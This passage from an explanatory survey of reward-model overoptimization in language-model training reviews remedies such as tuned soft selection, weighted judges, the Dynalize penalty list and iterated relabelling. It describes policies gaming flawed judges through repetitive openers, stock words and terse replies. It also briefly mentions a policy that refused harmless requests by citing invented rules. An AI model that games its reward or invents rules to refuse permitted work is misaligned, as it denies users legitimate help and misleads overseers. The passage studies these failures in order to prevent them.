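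HedgeTune can also tune a softer selection method, which picks among n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · s). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and at a very large λ the method becomes best-of-n. As with the KL-regularized optimum, quality peaks where its covariance with the score is zero. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with small trained judges on 800 prompts, each with 12,600 answers. Where best-of-n went past the peak in quality, tuning kept quality at the peak. Where a judge was misleading from the start, HedgeTune set λ to zero, so the judge's scores had no effect. But a gold model had scored all ten million answers, so the test gives little evidence of how many labels a developer needs.

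Wang and colleagues extended the method to several judges at once. Each judge gets a weight, and so does the reference policy's probability for the answer. An algorithm adjusts the weights, which can become negative, to maximize quality on labelled questions. They first tried this on multiple-choice science questions with one artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. With weights fitted to 200 questions, the combination usually did at least as well as the better of the model and the judge. When the judge was right less than 40% of the time, about the rate of random guessing, its weight turned negative, so its verdicts counted as evidence against an answer.

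They then combined four small language models on arithmetic problems, using each model's average log-probability per token as a score. Answers from Qwen2-1.5B were correct 44.1% of the time. Choosing among up to 200 of them with the fitted weights raised this to 66.0%, compared with 63.2% for the best version of ordinary best-of-n. With the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, the fitted weights had no advantage over best-of-n (84.3% against 84.5%).

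Labelling took little effort here because a program could check each candidate against a known answer. For essays or advice, people would have to rate the candidates. The weights are also the same for every prompt, so they can't account for a judge that is reliable on proofs but not on casual questions. A developer who trains the policy also has to refit the weights.

### Penalties written during training

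The next remedy waits until the policy has begun to exploit an error and then removes the reward for it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, call their method Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers that scored above their group's average, and can add one new habit at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

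judge's score − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the answer)

A habit leaves the list when no sampled answer shows it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counseling and story writing. Language models graded the results on separate benchmarks.

| Task | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, peak | With penalties, end |
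|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (scale of 0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One such reply is harmless, and a judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect repetition across answers.

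With the penalties, benchmark scores still slipped a little after their peak, but much less than without them. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmarks, which could have favored the method. Two other models regraded the counseling conversations and found gaps at least as large, but no human rated those conversations.

The method requires a language model to check every answer, and it can't act before a habit has appeared. It also depends on the monitoring model classifying the habit as bad. A monitor that shared GPT-4.1's error would not have penalized the policy that cited invented rules to refuse harmless requests.

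### A retrained reward model, exploited again

The list of bad habits is also a list of the reward model's errors, so Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counseling run. In each pair, the preferred answer showed none of the listed habits and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected answer showed at least one. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original.

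A policy trained on the new reward model alone failed in the same way: its benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize against the new model, it listed 15 habits. They describe these as mostly different from the first 20, though at least six have close counterparts on the first list, including asking several questions at once and repeating the user's message before asking a question. Retraining therefore seems to have left some old errors in place and exposed others.

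Much of the first list of habits concerned padding, but the second included replies so short that they seemed dismissive, such as a bare "Night." The new pairs may have taught the reward model to favor brevity too much, as length corrections sometimes do.

This test doesn't show that retraining always fails, because the new pairs contained no new human judgments. The original reward model helped choose the preferred answers, so any error missing from the list could pass into the new model.

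### New labels on the policy's own answers

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers don't have this weakness and are concentrated where the policy has moved. In the trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the 256 labels covered only about eight wrong answers. The same number of labels on the optimized policy's answers would have covered about 97 wrong answers.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested retraining the judge over four rounds with small models. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new judge and then a new policy. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive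 at such distances.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the judge more data. But a judge trained on only the newest labels also prevented the collapse. It had no more labels than the first-round judge, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number.

Restarting each round of training from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it never recovered from overoptimization in the second round, even though the judge had new labels. Improving the judge doesn't automatically undo what a policy learned from a worse one, so each correction may also require training the policy again.

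Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. In every round, the distributions of the judge's scores and the gold scores diverged again when the policy moved far from the newly labelled answers.

Whether further rounds would remove the remaining errors depends on the optimization pressure. Suppose each round repairs every kind of overrated answer that has come to dominate the output, and training restarts from the reference policy at the same reward weight. At a weight of 5, a kind of answer that starts at 2% of the output must score 0.8 points above the others to reach half. One that starts at one in a million needs a lead of 2.8 points. The process ends when no remaining error gives any kind of answer the lead it needs. Smaller errors survive, but the policy can't gain much from them at that weight. If the developer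 doubles the weight, the required leads halve, and some surviving errors become large enough to exploit.

This reasoning assumes that repairs last and don't create new errors. A judge trained only on the latest labels may lose an earlier repair, and the policy could then return to an old exploit. The dismissively short counseling replies suggest that a repair can also create an error in the opposite direction. In either case, the judge's errors can keep changing from round to round.

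A process that converges still only brings the judge closer to the labeller. In these experiments the labels were true quality by definition, but human raters can share a judge's preference for long answers, as work on AlpacaEval found. More rounds of their labels would teach the judge that preference more precisely.
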